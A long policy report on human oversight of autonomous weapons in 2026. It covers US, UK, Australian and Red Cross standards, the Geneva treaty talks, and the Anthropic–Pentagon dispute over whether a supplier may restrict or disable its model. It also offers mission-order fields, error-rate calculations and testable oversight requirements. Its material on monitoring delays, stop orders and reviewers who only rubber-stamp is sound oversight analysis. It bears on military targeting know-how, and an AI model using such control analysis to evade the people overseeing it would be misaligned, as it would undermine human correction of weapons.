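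On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. No published update had come to light by 5 December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to US policy. The Pentagon may have finished a new version without releasing it.

The memorandum says little about what the update will contain. It says the update should secure AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and that officials should review it every year. Military AI must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Being able to stop a system after its first mistake might satisfy this definition, as it might the directive's definition of a supervised weapon. The memorandum accuses rival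 countries of using AI with little regard for "appropriate human oversight", but it does not require a person to approve targets.

Critics and supporters interpret the National Security Presidential Memorandum on AI differently. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US civil liberties group, criticizes it in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). In its introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, not outside regulators, accountable for AI.

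It is reasonable to rely on commanders, because they know the mission and already answer for the use of other weapons. But this means that a commander who wants a weapon quickly also decides whether it is ready. The 2023 directive addresses this conflict by giving the decision to officials further from the battlefield. If the update shortens or removes the senior reviews, it could considerably reduce human control while keeping the words "appropriate levels of human judgment".

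### Britain and Australia

The UK's Ministry of Defence adopted a similar phrase in 2022, requiring "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. "Involvement" is arguably a weaker word than "judgment", since someone can be involved in a decision without making it.

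British officials have also said that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop them. How much this rules out depends on the definition of "autonomous". In 2017 the Ministry of Defence's doctrine described an autonomous system as one that can understand higher-level intent and direction. A drone that waits over a battlefield and attacks any radar whose signal matches one in its library can't do this, so it would not have counted as autonomous. A House of Lords committee urged the government in 2023 to adopt a workable definition, but the government declined.

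Australia took a different approach in a 2019 paper for the UN talks, describing a layered "system of control" that runs from legal review and design through testing, training and rules of engagement to an assessment after the weapon's use. On this view, asking only whether a person approves the final step is too narrow, because people have already controlled the weapon at many earlier points.

The Australian approach is the best answer to the view that an "approve" button is enough. It describes how armed forces control weapons in practice, and it would make someone responsible for an outdated database entry as well as for the strike. But dividing control into layers can still leave a gap. Everyone involved with the Patriot batteries in 2003 had some control, from the programmers who wrote the criteria to the officers who wrote the rules, but nobody had considered the case of an allied Tornado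 returning to Kuwait.

In 2023, the United States, Britain, Australia and several other allies proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons. The draft would mainly have banned weapons that nobody could use without breaking existing law, and set out measures to help states comply with that law.

### What the Red Cross wants instead

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as a guardian of the law of armed conflict, thinks that existing law needs to be supplemented with specific limits on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has called for states to ban those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack human beings.

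For all other autonomous weapons, the Red Cross proposes limiting targets to objects that are military by nature and allowing use only in situations where no civilians are present. It would also limit the duration, area and scale of use. A person should be able to supervise the weapon and intervene or switch it off in time.

The table applies these standards to two invented cases. In the first, a drone spends an hour over an empty stretch of sea and attacks any radar of one military type. In the second, a drone spends an hour over a town and attacks anyone carrying a rifle.

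| Policy | Standard | Radar drone at sea | Rifle drone over a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Allowed after senior review | No outright ban, but it should struggle to pass review |
| United Kingdom | Context-appropriate human involvement | Probably allowed if people set the limits | No outright ban |
| Australia | A system of control in layers | Probably allowed after testing and legal review | No outright ban |
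| Red Cross | Two bans, with strict limits on the rest | Possibly allowed with supervision | Banned |

The drone over the town would probably be unlawful under existing rules as well, because a police officer or a farmer may carry a rifle. The policies differ more over a better-designed weapon that picks out soldiers on an open battlefield. The Red Cross would ban it because it believes a machine shouldn't decide to kill a person. The three governments would ask whether its users could follow the law.

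"Meaningful human control", a phrase used constantly in this debate, is a proposed standard under which people's reasons and responsibility must govern what a weapon does. Its supporters agree that clicking "approve" without understanding the target doesn't meet the standard, but they agree much less on how a state would show that it had met it. US officials have long preferred the term "judgment" to "control".

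### Two years of drafting in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. An expert group has been working on a draft text. Versions from 2025 described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without a person intervening in those tasks. They would have banned weapons that can't comply with the law and required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over others.

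By September 2026 the group had adopted a report that Løvold calls heavily watered down (*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The convention's review conference, held about every five years, then took up the matter in Geneva from 16 November.

On the first day Russia blocked the agenda. A clear majority of states still backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening the key words were in square brackets, which diplomats use for text they haven't agreed on. According to Løvold, whose newsletter favours a treaty, the supporters gave way during the night of 20 November. At about two in the morning the draft still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "elaborate" had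 replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write an instrument. States will decide only after that whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

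The United States argued for voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions. Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons and raised procedural objections. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 states support a binding instrument, although JURIST describes the same 98 as supporting one or being open to negotiating one. If all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up about three-quarters of its members.

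China's earlier position was harder to classify. In papers for the talks, most recently in 2022, it supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but described these as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by themselves. If a weapon must have all five features to count, adding an off switch would exempt it from the ban.

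Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, as Russia and the United States say, but that is a weak reason to have no further rules, because two governments can apply the same duty to a drone on a four-hour patrol and reach opposite conclusions. A treaty could settle such disagreements by setting a specific limit. A better objection to a treaty is that compliance would be hard to verify, because inspectors who examined a drone could not tell which software setting its crew used the next day.

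Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one among themselves, outside the convention. States did this with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s, after failing to get the bans they wanted by consensus. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them would bind mostly states that already favour restraint, though it might still affect what arms companies can sell.

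### Can a supplier set the limit?

Because the law doesn't forbid autonomous target selection, a contract can be stricter than the law. Anthropic's terms for national security customers prohibited the use of its AI model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term, and it refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. This chronology comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a little-known news site's detailed summary of the later court opinion.

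Anthropic publicly defended the restriction by arguing that current AI models aren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, which could endanger troops as well as civilians. In court it argued that the government had punished it for its views. The company also denied having any back door or remote "kill switch" in Claude.

The Pentagon argued that a commander can't depend on software whose maker might object to the mission. It cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. An under secretary wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a government that sets bad rules for weapons but not a company's board.

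Courts have split over the government's designations of Anthropic as a risk, ruling under two different laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside one designation. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company and had no articulable basis to believe it would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law did not require a bad motive. They reasoned that even without a kill switch, Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using an old version forever.

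Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception and didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The request still appeared to be pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. No decision had been reported by 5 December. The case is about the meaning of "supply chain risk" and the company's rights, so it won't settle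 whether fully autonomous weapons are lawful or wise.

The restriction would also have prevented less than its wording implies. Central Command reportedly used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets in Iran from 28 February, two days after Anthropic's refusal. People approved those strikes, so this use probably didn't count as autonomous warfare under the contract. The word "lethal" also wouldn't have covered most jamming. To limit how far its software shapes target selection, a supplier would have to write terms about how targets are ranked and nominated, and then find out how the software was being used on classified networks.

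The June memorandum makes such terms harder to keep. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of a military AI system, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. These limits are tighter than those on waivers for autonomous weapons, for which the 2023 directive sets no fixed end date.

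The ban on undisclosed changes is easy to defend, because a crew that trained with one version of a targeting program shouldn't discover in combat that the supplier has replaced it. It is less clear that the memorandum forbids a disclosed restriction on use. A contract term doesn't give a company the technical ability to block a use, and the government could breach it and argue about damages later. A model that its maker has trained to refuse certain requests is closer to what the memorandum prohibits, because the refusal takes effect while the operator is using the model.

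The power a supplier gains by restricting use of its model depends mainly on whether the military can buy the same capability elsewhere. The company's terms could in effect become national policy if it sold the only usable model. If the Pentagon had five to choose from, it could use another for the forbidden task and keep the first for everything else. The memorandum also orders agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors, which would weaken any one company's veto without anyone having to label that company a security risk.

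## How can oversight be written as limits on a mission?

Laws, directives and supplier contracts have to cover thousands of missions, so they use general words such as "appropriate". A commander planning one mission can be much more exact, specifying the type of radar a drone may attack, the area it may search, and the minute it must stop.

### Weapon, surroundings and people

The fullest public account of how to do this is *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), from a joint project of the Red Cross and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. An autonomous weapon is triggered by its surroundings, so the person who activates it doesn't know exactly what it will hit, where or when. Limits have to make up for this uncertainty, so that users have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects where it is used and still exercise judgement over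 the use of force.

They sort the limits into three groups:

- **Limits on the weapon** restrict its targets, area, running time and number of munitions. They can also make it shut down, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or strays outside those bounds.
- **Limits on the surroundings** confine the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians out with warnings, barriers and exclusion zones.
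- **Limits on how people and the weapon interact** let trained users watch what it is doing and step in.

Limits on a weapon's surroundings have a mixed record. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes a case where they suited the weapon very well. The CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy introduced in 1979, was anchored in deep water and would release a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. There were no civilians at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarine crews would know where the minefields were. On land, armies put up fences and warning signs around minefields, but these protected civilians so poorly that a treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

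Supervision takes a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who recommended one person for each vehicle, one for each payload (such as a camera or a weapon), and one safety officer. Four drones with one camera each would need nine people, and 40 such drones would need 81.

When experts tested these limits on invented missions at a 2019 workshop, no single combination worked for every mission. Boulanin and colleagues expect most missions to need all three groups, in different proportions. For example, if an enemy can jam the control link, operators may lose the ability to supervise the weapon mid-mission, so the limits on the weapon have to be tighter from the start. They think weapons aimed at people will probably always need human supervision or direct control, because a soldier can surrender suddenly and geographic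 limits can't account for that.

### The fields of an order

Ten fields are enough to turn these groups into a form that a commander can fill in. The example is a drone that hunts for one type of radar, here called type K.

| Field | Example entry | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted target type | Type K radars that are transmitting | Attacking whatever else sends out a signal |
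| Excluded objects | Anything within 1 km of the airport or the hospital | Hitting a real target beside a protected place |
| Area | A marked box of 10 by 10 km | Searching a town that nobody has checked |
| Duration | 02:00 to 04:00 | Acting on an approval that has gone out of date |
| Number of engagements | One | Repeating the same error |
| Confidence threshold | A match score of at least 95% | Attacking on a weak match |
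| Age of data | A survey of the box less than an hour old | Relying on an old picture of who is there |
| Approval authority | The wing commander, before launch | Leaving nobody responsible |
| Abort route | A stop order on either of two channels, then a flight to an empty stretch of sea | Having no way to stop the drone, or nowhere safe to send it |
| Action on lost contact | Abort after 30 seconds | Letting the enemy's jamming remove the supervisor |

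Some of these entries depend on one another. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s, for example, would search the whole area its target could have reached since launch. A ship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 600 square kilometres after 15 minutes, and about 2,400 after 30. Doubling the age of the data quadruples the area, so a commander who accepts older data on a moving target must also accept a much wider search.

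The limits on the surroundings are the hardest to hand over to software. A drone can check its clock and position, but not whether a neutral army moved a type K radar into the box yesterday. A person has to check that, and the order should state who checked and when.

Software also needs exact definitions of words such as "area" and "abort" to enforce an order. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) presents work on formal vocabularies for this purpose. Boulanin and colleagues warn that specifying human control in technical detail in international rules could be counterproductive. This warning applies much less to an order, because an order lasts for one mission and the commander can rewrite it the next day.

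### Rules that Aegis crews write for their ships

US Navy crews have been setting limits of this kind since the 1980s. Aegis, the combat system on the Navy's cruisers and destroyers, is built around a radar that can track more than 100 objects at once. Crews program its automatic responses with if-then rules called doctrine statements. (Elsewhere in the armed forces, "doctrine" usually means written guidance for people.)

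In a 1987 article in the *Naval Engineers Journal*, John Gersh listed the conditions a statement can contain. They cover an object's range, bearing, altitude, course and speed, whether it is approaching and how close it will pass. They also cover its identity, its reply to an electronic identification query, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. An invented example is: if an object in the air is within 15 kilometres, is approaching at more than 900 kilometres an hour and has not replied as a friend, engage it. When an object meets those conditions, Aegis can select a weapon and launch it without further human action.

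*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals, describes this function as a way to "adjust and select automated system reactions". Crews write general and threat-specific statements before they deploy, and should update them when the ship moves to another region. The Patriot batteries of 2003 were not adapted to their region in this way.

Captains also set limits for people. *Battle Orders*, an undated set of Navy course slides, advises captains to decide how much latitude the tactical action officer will have to release weapons, and to prepare engagement criteria for a sudden change from peace to combat. These instructions have to agree with the software's rules, because a captain who reserves every launch decision in the battle orders doesn't actually control every launch if a doctrine statement allows the ship to fire by itself. The Navy guards against this with a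 keyed switch that blocks missile launches, and it normally keeps a person in the loop even though Aegis can operate with one on the loop.

The rules can also conflict. Aegis operators have said in interviews that they distrust the automatic mode partly because they don't fully understand how the rules interact. Suppose one rule forbids engaging anything in a civil airway, while another orders the ship to engage anything fast and close. A missile flying down the airway meets the conditions of both, so somebody has to decide in advance which rule takes priority. Giving priority to the prohibition is safer for airliners but dangerous for the ship unless an officer can override it quickly.

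### How many wrong attacks should a commander expect?

Staff can compare two versions of an order with a short calculation. Suppose the drone is searching for type K radars in a region where other emitters have similar signals, such as a neutral army's radars. Then:

Expected wrong engagements = (D + R × T) × A × p

D is the number of similar emitters per square kilometre at the start, R is the number that arrive per square kilometre per hour, and T is the length of the mission in hours. A is the area, and p is the chance that the drone mistakes one of these emitters for a target.

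With the invented values D = 0.02, R = 0.005 and p = 3%, the drone would encounter (0.02 + 0.01) × 100 = 3 similar emitters in a box of 100 square kilometres over two hours, and the expected number of wrong engagements would be 0.09. In 400 square kilometres over six hours, it would encounter 20, and the expected number would be 0.6. The chance of at least one wrong engagement is about 9% on the narrow mission and 45% on the wide one.

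Quadrupling the area quadruples the risk, but tripling the time multiplies it by only 1.7, because two-thirds of the emitters on the narrow mission were there from the start. Time would matter more in a busy port, where new ships keep arriving.

The calculation assumes that emitters are spread evenly and arrive at a steady rate. It also assumes that the drone examines each one once, makes its errors independently, attacks whatever it misidentifies, and carries enough missiles to do so. Some of these assumptions are optimistic. If the drone examined an emitter every ten minutes for two hours, with an independent 3% chance of error each time, it would have about a 31% chance of misidentifying that emitter at least once.

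The Pentagon faced this problem with LOCAAS, a weapon it developed after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers. According to Work, it could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets. The tests succeeded, but Pentagon leaders never fielded the weapon because they considered the risk of unintended engagements too high, especially if the search area or duration grew. A data link to an operator could have reduced the risk, but it would have cost more and given an enemy something to attack.

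A commander who needs the wide mission can still reduce the risk in other ways:

| Version of the wide mission | Expected wrong engagements |
|---|---|
| No further limits | 0.60 |
| Cap of one engagement, independent errors | 0.45 |
| Cap of one engagement, one shared fault | 0.03 |
| Approval by a person who stops 35% of wrong attacks | 0.39 |
| Approval by a person who stops 80% of wrong attacks | 0.12 |
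| Area and time cut back to the narrow mission | 0.09 |

The figures for the cap assume that no real target in the area uses up the permitted attack. If the drone's errors are independent, a cap of one does little, because it cannot prevent the first mistake. It is far more useful against a shared fault. Suppose there is a 3% chance that an entry in the threat library is wrong, in which case the drone misidentifies all 20 emitters. Without a cap, the expected number of wrong engagements is still 0.6, but the drone would make either none or 20, and a cap of one would stop it after the first.

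The value of approval depends on how likely the person is to notice the mistake. The 35% figure matches how often students in the 1999 flight simulation resisted a wrong instruction, and the 80% figure assumes a reviewer with a recent image of each site. Requiring approval also means that jamming the link would prevent the right attacks along with the wrong ones.

Even the narrow mission would produce nine wrong engagements on average if an air force repeated it a hundred times, although each order looked careful by itself. A headquarters that approves orders one at a time could easily miss this, so somebody there should add up the expected wrong engagements across all the orders.

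### Three sample orders

These invented orders use the same fields for three different systems.

**A jammer that protects a convoy**

> The jammer may jam drone control links within 5 kilometres of the convoy between 06:00 and 09:00. A match score of 60% is enough to jam a signal that is less than two seconds old. The jammer must stay off every channel on the restricted frequency list and use no more than 20 watts. No burst may last longer than 30 seconds, and the jammer must listen for 5 seconds before the next. Bursts need no separate approval. The convoy commander can stop all jamming by cutting the power. If contact with headquarters fails, the jammer must pause for 10 seconds in case its jamming is the cause.

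**A target-nomination system**

> The software may nominate air-defence radars and missile launchers in the eastern sector until 18:00. Each nomination must show the model version, the match score, the sources and their age, and what else the object could be. Images of buildings must be less than a day old, and positions of vehicles less than five minutes old. Each reviewer may receive no more than ten nominations an hour. The duty officer approves or refuses each nomination, and a second officer must agree if there may be civilians within 500 metres. The software may nominate a refused target again only with new evidence. If a data feed fails, the software must stop using it to nominate targets.

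**A radar-hunting drone**

> The drone may attack one transmitting type K radar inside the marked box of 10 by 10 kilometres between 02:00 and 04:00. The match score must be at least 95%. The drone must not attack within 1 kilometre of the airport or the hospital. The wing commander must approve the launch, and may do so only if intelligence staff have confirmed within the past hour that no friendly or neutral unit has a type K radar in the box. The control team can abort on either of two channels. If contact fails for 30 seconds, or the time runs out, the drone must fly to the disposal area at sea and destroy itself.

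Swapping a single line between these orders can make them fail. If the jammer needed an officer's approval for each burst, a drone could reach the convoy before the approval came. If the jammer shut down permanently whenever it lost contact, an enemy could disable it by jamming the headquarters' radio. The radar-hunting drone should abort when it loses contact, because it might otherwise patrol alone for hours, as a Harpy can, and nobody can reverse a strike.

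A 60% threshold is tolerable for a 30-second burst on a channel that no one else needs, but it would be reckless for a warhead. The drone's cap limits damage, while the cap on nominations ensures that the reviewer has six minutes for each one. Boulanin and colleagues warn that a system is in effect autonomous if people only rubber-stamp its choices, whatever its makers call it.

Several lines in the nomination order come from draft procedures on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site. Under these procedures, proposed in 2026, an operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identifier and a flag for doubtful data, and the commander acknowledges each before authorising a strike. A legal officer then goes through five questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI and "If you had ten more seconds, what would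 you ask before authorisation?"

These are good questions, but in the article's scenario the commander has 90 seconds and the legal officer has 30. That is six seconds a question, which is only enough time to give an answer they already have. The procedure would work much better if staff had to answer most of the questions before the time limits began, or if a missing answer automatically stopped the strike. Under the draft, flagging data as doubtful only changes the paperwork and the review afterwards.

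### Where limits fall short

**Limits can be too broad.** A commander could fill in every field and still authorise attacks on "hostile emitters" across a whole province for a week. One remedy is to require a more senior officer's approval whenever the expected number of wrong engagements exceeds a set threshold. But staff under pressure might choose inputs that keep the estimate below the threshold, and in a war nobody may have counted the similar emitters. If there were 0.1 similar emitters per square kilometre at the start instead of 0.02, the expected number of wrong engagements for the narrow mission would rise from 0.09 to 0.33.

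Staff can use the formula to choose between two orders even when they don't trust its forecast for either. The wide mission carries 6.7 times the risk of the narrow one whether the drone's error rate is 3% or 1%, because the same rate applies to both missions.

**A system can misidentify targets even within its mission limits.** Restricting it to a small area reduces the number of chances for a mistake, but does not make each one less dangerous. Boulanin and colleagues add that technical features such as heat, weight or a radio signature cannot by themselves establish that an object is a lawful target, because its use can change while these features stay the same.

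The equipment that a limit depends on can also fail. Before the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet in 2024, its data link had dropped out repeatedly, and its identification displays were showing old or missing information. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* reports that the people on watch did not clearly understand which identification functions were working. A rule against firing on aircraft that reply as friends offers little protection when the reply never reaches the screen. An order can withdraw permission to fire automatically whenever an identification function fails, but this works only if a person or the software detects the failure.

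Software can sometimes enforce an exclusion better than a crew under stress. When USS Vincennes, another Aegis cruiser, shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the aircraft was climbing along its assigned airway and transmitting a civilian code. The crew mistakenly associated the aircraft with a military code. Boulanin and colleagues attribute the error to too little trust in the system, while Work blames an overload of simultaneous threats. On either account, a rule that blocked launches against climbing aircraft with civilian codes in an airway could have made the crew check again. But the captain would need to be able to override the rule, because an enemy pilot could imitate an airliner, and a captain convinced that an attack was coming might well have overridden it.

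**Conditions can change after approval.** Short missions leave less time for this to happen, and crews can revise their systems' settings. Janes reported that the captain of the destroyer USS Carney credited sailors and specialists on shore with adapting the ship's use of Aegis against missiles and drones in the Red Sea. This is encouraging for a ship with a radio link and experts to call, but a drone that has lost contact keeps the limits it had at launch.

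A recent survey doesn't fully solve this either. At the arrival rate in the example, a new similar emitter appears in the narrow box every two hours on average, so an hour-old survey would have missed at least one about 39% of the time. The drone's order could require a newer survey, but then an aircraft would have to keep watching the box. If an aircraft can do that, its crew may be able to approve the attack as well.

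**Limits can also be too strict.** Work objects to any blanket demand for real-time supervision. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 submunitions, each of which can pick out and attack an armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 people, and Work fears that commanders would use less precise weapons instead, which could do more harm. His argument is persuasive for this bomb, which covers an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet (7 hectares), because very little can change there in a few seconds. It is much less persuasive for the drone in the example, which searches about 1,400 times that area for two hours.

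Limits on a mission work only if the weapon can carry them out. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that brittle or opaque software is a design problem, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely settled by the time a system reaches the field. Aegis crews can write their own rules because engineers built the system to accept them. If a drone has no timer for lost contact, a commander's instruction to abort after 30 seconds without contact has no effect, and nobody can add the timer just before the mission.

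## How can oversight be written as a design requirement and tested?

A requirement such as "abort after 30 seconds without contact" is easy to write and test, but "the commander shall have meaningful human control" is much harder because people must agree on what it means before they can test a system against it.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the phrase a definition that engineers have since tried to use. They start from the problem that a person can be in the loop without controlling anything, and propose two necessary conditions:

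- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

A system can give correct answers without tracking the right facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking therefore depends on what the system would do if the facts were different, such as whether it would report children if they were at the target.

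Testers can check what a target nomination depends on by changing one fact at a time. Suppose the software nominates a building as a headquarters because military trucks are parked outside. If the testers replace the trucks with school buses, the nomination should disappear. They can also change the commander's reasons for attacking a target. If the commander cancels tonight's bomber raid, a radar that threatened only that raid should drop down the list. Software that ranks radars only by type would fail this test.

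Tracing can fail even when everyone means well, because programmers and commanders may each meet only half of the condition. Programmers may know the software's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the software.

Meeting these conditions doesn't make an attack lawful. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both, because the weapon does what the commander wants and it is clear who is to blame. The definition also doesn't specify whose reasons the system should track. A commander who wants speed and a lawyer who wants further review would give the engineers different requirements.

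### Four properties for designers

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns the two conditions into four properties that designers can work towards. Its examples are self-driving cars and hiring software, so the table extends its ideas to targeting.

| Property | In software that nominates targets | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The system has an explicit domain of morally acceptable use and stays within it | It may nominate radars and launchers in one sector, and may not score people even if it could | It nominates anything with a high enough score |
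| People and software have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits | The officer knows what "military building" and "90%" mean in this software | The officer reads a match score as the chance that the target is lawful |
| People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility | The officer who answers for the strike can open the evidence, request a new image and refuse | The officer signs for targets without being able to see why the software chose them |
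| Each action links back to decisions by people who knew they were responsible | Records show who set the cut-off, who checked the label and who approved the strike | Investigators find only the last officer's name |

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take a rule for the third property from earlier research, which amounts to:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

An officer who may cancel any strike but has only two seconds to examine each one has more authority than ability. Responsibility can also exceed authority, as when an analyst takes the blame for a wrong database entry that they had no permission to change.

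Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, and treat each as a matter of degree. This is reasonable for a theory, but a buyer deciding whether to accept a system needs a pass mark.

### Turning approval into numbers

An officer who clicks "accept" every five seconds satisfies a rule that a person must approve every target. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight". It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently.

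The table turns the rule into six requirements for nominations of buildings. The numbers are only examples.

| Requirement | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence shown | An image less than a day old, the sources and their ages, and what else the building could be | Remove one item and check that the software blocks approval |
| Minimum review time | Six minutes available for each nomination | Time competent reviewers as they look for known errors |
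| Workload ceiling | Seven nominations an hour for each reviewer | Send 100 at once and check that the rest wait |
| Refusal without penalty | A refusal stops the strike unless new evidence arrives, and doesn't count against the officer | Have a superior try to push a refused target through, and audit performance reports |
| Time for a stop order to take effect | The weapon breaks off within 5 seconds of the order | Send orders at random moments, including while jamming the link |
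| Record of the decision | Who decided, what they saw, which software version they used, and why | Ask an outsider to reconstruct ten decisions from the records |

The review time and the workload ceiling determine how many reviewers the headquarters needs. If reviewers should be busy no more than 70% of the time, each can spend 42 minutes of every hour reviewing, which is enough for seven nominations. Software that produces 60 nominations an hour therefore needs nine reviewers. A headquarters with only three reviewers should receive at most 21 nominations an hour, even if the software can produce more.

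A buyer can't tell how much human review software will need from its accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. Neither was a targeting system, but a buyer of targeting software could run the same comparison.

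For stop orders, the delay before anyone sends the order matters too. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which is about how AI companies review their own software agents, proposes measuring three delays separately: until a monitor flags a problem, until a person reviews it, and until someone corrects it. Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres a second. If a sensor takes 20 seconds to flag a bus near the target, an officer takes 15 to send the order, and the drone takes 5 to break off, the drone covers 1,200 metres. If the bus appears when the drone is closer than that, the stop order will come too late, even though the drone met its five-second requirement.

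*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that oversight in general works only if errors are detectable, the person overseeing the system can identify them, and the available interventions are effective. If the evidence reveals 90% of wrong targets, the officer notices 90% of those, and 90% of the officer's refusals stop the strike, oversight stops only about 73% of strikes on wrong targets.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence, would organise such results around explicit "assurance claims", each with its evidence. A claim such as "in 200 trials, half of them with the link jammed, the weapon broke off within five seconds 198 times" is stronger than "operators can stop the weapon" because a buyer can accept or reject it.

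### What Britain and an Australian draft ask for

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is a directive for the ministry's own AI projects. It expressly covers decision-support software, which US Directive 3000.09 mostly does not. For every context in which people use a system, the project must state where humans are involved and who is ultimately responsible. It must also set bounds on the system's behaviour, define performance targets, and write human-factors requirements with acceptance criteria. After an update, testers must check the old behaviour as well as the new.

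The directive leaves the numbers to each project. For example, staff must monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* says this phrase has not yet been turned into concrete contract terms. *UK MoD awards 26 companies contracts to develop AI targeting system*, by the campaign group Drone Wars, calls Britain's broader policy of "appropriate human involvement" "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That is too harsh for JSP 936, because the directive requires each project to have acceptance criteria. But outsiders usually can't see which criteria a project chose. The directive's second part, an ethical risk toolkit, isn't public either, according to AI Knowledge Tree, a discussion tool made with the ministry's research laboratory.

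Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes a newer handbook from the UK's Defence AI Centre, which offers templates for recording a model's purpose, performance and limits. These templates would help an investigator, but an officer reviewing a target nomination on screen needs a much shorter version.

The Australian draft procedures on The Cove start from that officer's position. They are suggestions for units to try and have no official force.

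| Requirement | JSP 936 | Australian draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence shown | Projects should identify other sources of information besides the AI | The commander hears the score, the model and the origin of the data |
| Review time | No figure | No minimum, and units set a maximum delay for a second officer's check |
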